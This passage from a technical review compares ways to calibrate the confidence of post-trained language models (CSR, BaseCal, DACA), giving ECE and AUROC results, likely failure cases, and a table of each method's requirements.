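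In the paper, three instruction-tuned models were trained on HotpotQA without the paragraphs that accompany its questions, then tested on four sets of factual questions. Confidence was e^(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy of 16 samples.

| Model | ECE before → after CSR | AUROC before → after CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 → 0.108 | 0.747 → 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 → 0.111 | 0.788 → 0.868 |
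| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.130 | 0.743 → 0.805 |

Ordinary RLVR barely changed these averages. The agreement term needs to be combined with the correctness term, since training Llama on agreement alone reduced its accuracy on HotpotQA to about 3%. Late in training, when λ = 1.2, the combined reward gives 1 to a right answer that appears only once among eight attempts, but 1.2 to a wrong answer that is equally rare. CSR may therefore discourage right answers that the model has only begun to find. This could be one reason it raised Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 19% to only 27%, while RLVR raised it to 31%.

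CSR draws no extra samples during training, but a judge has to compare the attempts in pairs. CSR also doesn't train the model to state its confidence, so a user still needs several samples per question. A developer could combine CSR with training confidence last by collecting new agreement labels from the CSR model and training a student on them. The paper does not test this.

### Keeping the base model as the reference

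All the remedies so far update confidence to fit the current model. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the base model to measure confidence in the post-trained model's answers. The confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the tokens of an answer. A version that requires less compute trains a linear map from the post-trained model's final hidden states to those of the base model, then applies the base model's output layer. Training the map requires up to 10,000 questions but not their correct answers.

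| Post-trained model | TriviaQA: ECE with its own probabilities | TriviaQA: ECE with the base model's | Natural Questions: ECE with its own | Natural Questions: ECE with the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

This makes sense if post-training has mostly added overconfidence. Suppose both models are right on 60% of a group of questions, but post-training has raised the probability of the usual answer from 0.6 to 0.95. The base model's 0.6 is then the better estimate of accuracy.

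BaseCal should fail on facts learned in post-training. If the base model gives a right answer a probability of 0.1 and the post-trained model now gives that answer every time, BaseCal will tend to report low confidence in an answer that is nearly always right. The effect is weaker for long names, because the later parts of a name are easy to predict from the first and raise the average over tokens. Forgotten facts are less of a problem. If the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, it can give the post-trained model's new wrong answer at most 0.1. BaseCal scores that new answer, whereas an old confidence label attached to the question would still be 90%.

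The experiments do not test the case of added knowledge, because none of their question sets (four factual sets and MMLU) separates facts the model learned in post-training from facts it already knew. The method also worked on Olmo2 after SFT, DPO and RLVR, but this result, too, is only an average over trivia questions. Tan and colleagues leave complex reasoning to later work.

Zollo and colleagues tried the same idea on five Qwen3 reasoning models, and it failed. The base models' probabilities for the final answers had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for agreement among 100 samples. On GSM8K, the reasoning models were right 91% of the time on average, but the calibration error, measured with a root-mean-square form of ECE, was about 0.8. With so few wrong answers, most of this error must be underconfidence, as one would expect if the base model assigns low probability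 to answers it could not have produced.

But this result does not isolate the effect of added knowledge either, because long reasoning may explain much of the failure. The base models judged the answers without the reasoning that led to them, and including the reasoning lowered the AUROC further, to between 0.34 and 0.43. The method also failed on TriviaQA, where BaseCal had done well with short, direct answers from other models. Teaching a model randomly chosen facts and then applying BaseCal to its short answers about them would separate the effect of added knowledge from that of long reasoning.

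An earlier method, DACA, adjusts the post-trained model's probabilities with a single temperature. It avoids part of the problem by fitting that temperature only on questions where the base and post-trained models choose the same option, so new answers that the base model would reject don't affect the fit. DACA works only for multiple-choice questions, and its ECE on MMLU was 0.047 to 0.070 across the three models, compared with 0.038 to 0.047 for BaseCal.

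### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Correct answers | Access to the model | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agreement labels, confidence last | Only to correct agreement for accuracy | Fine-tuning | Often 10 to 100 answers per training question, after every update |
| Two-answer recalibration | No | Answers and an existing confidence score | Two answers per calibration question |
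| EpiCaR | Yes | Fine-tuning | In every round of training |
| RLCR | Yes | Reinforcement learning | Only the attempts that RL already makes |
| CalibSFT, then RL | Yes | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 50 responses per training question, plus the RL attempts |
| CSR | Yes | Reinforcement learning | The RL attempts, and several answers per question in use |
| BaseCal | No | The base model; the cheaper version also reads the student's hidden states | No |
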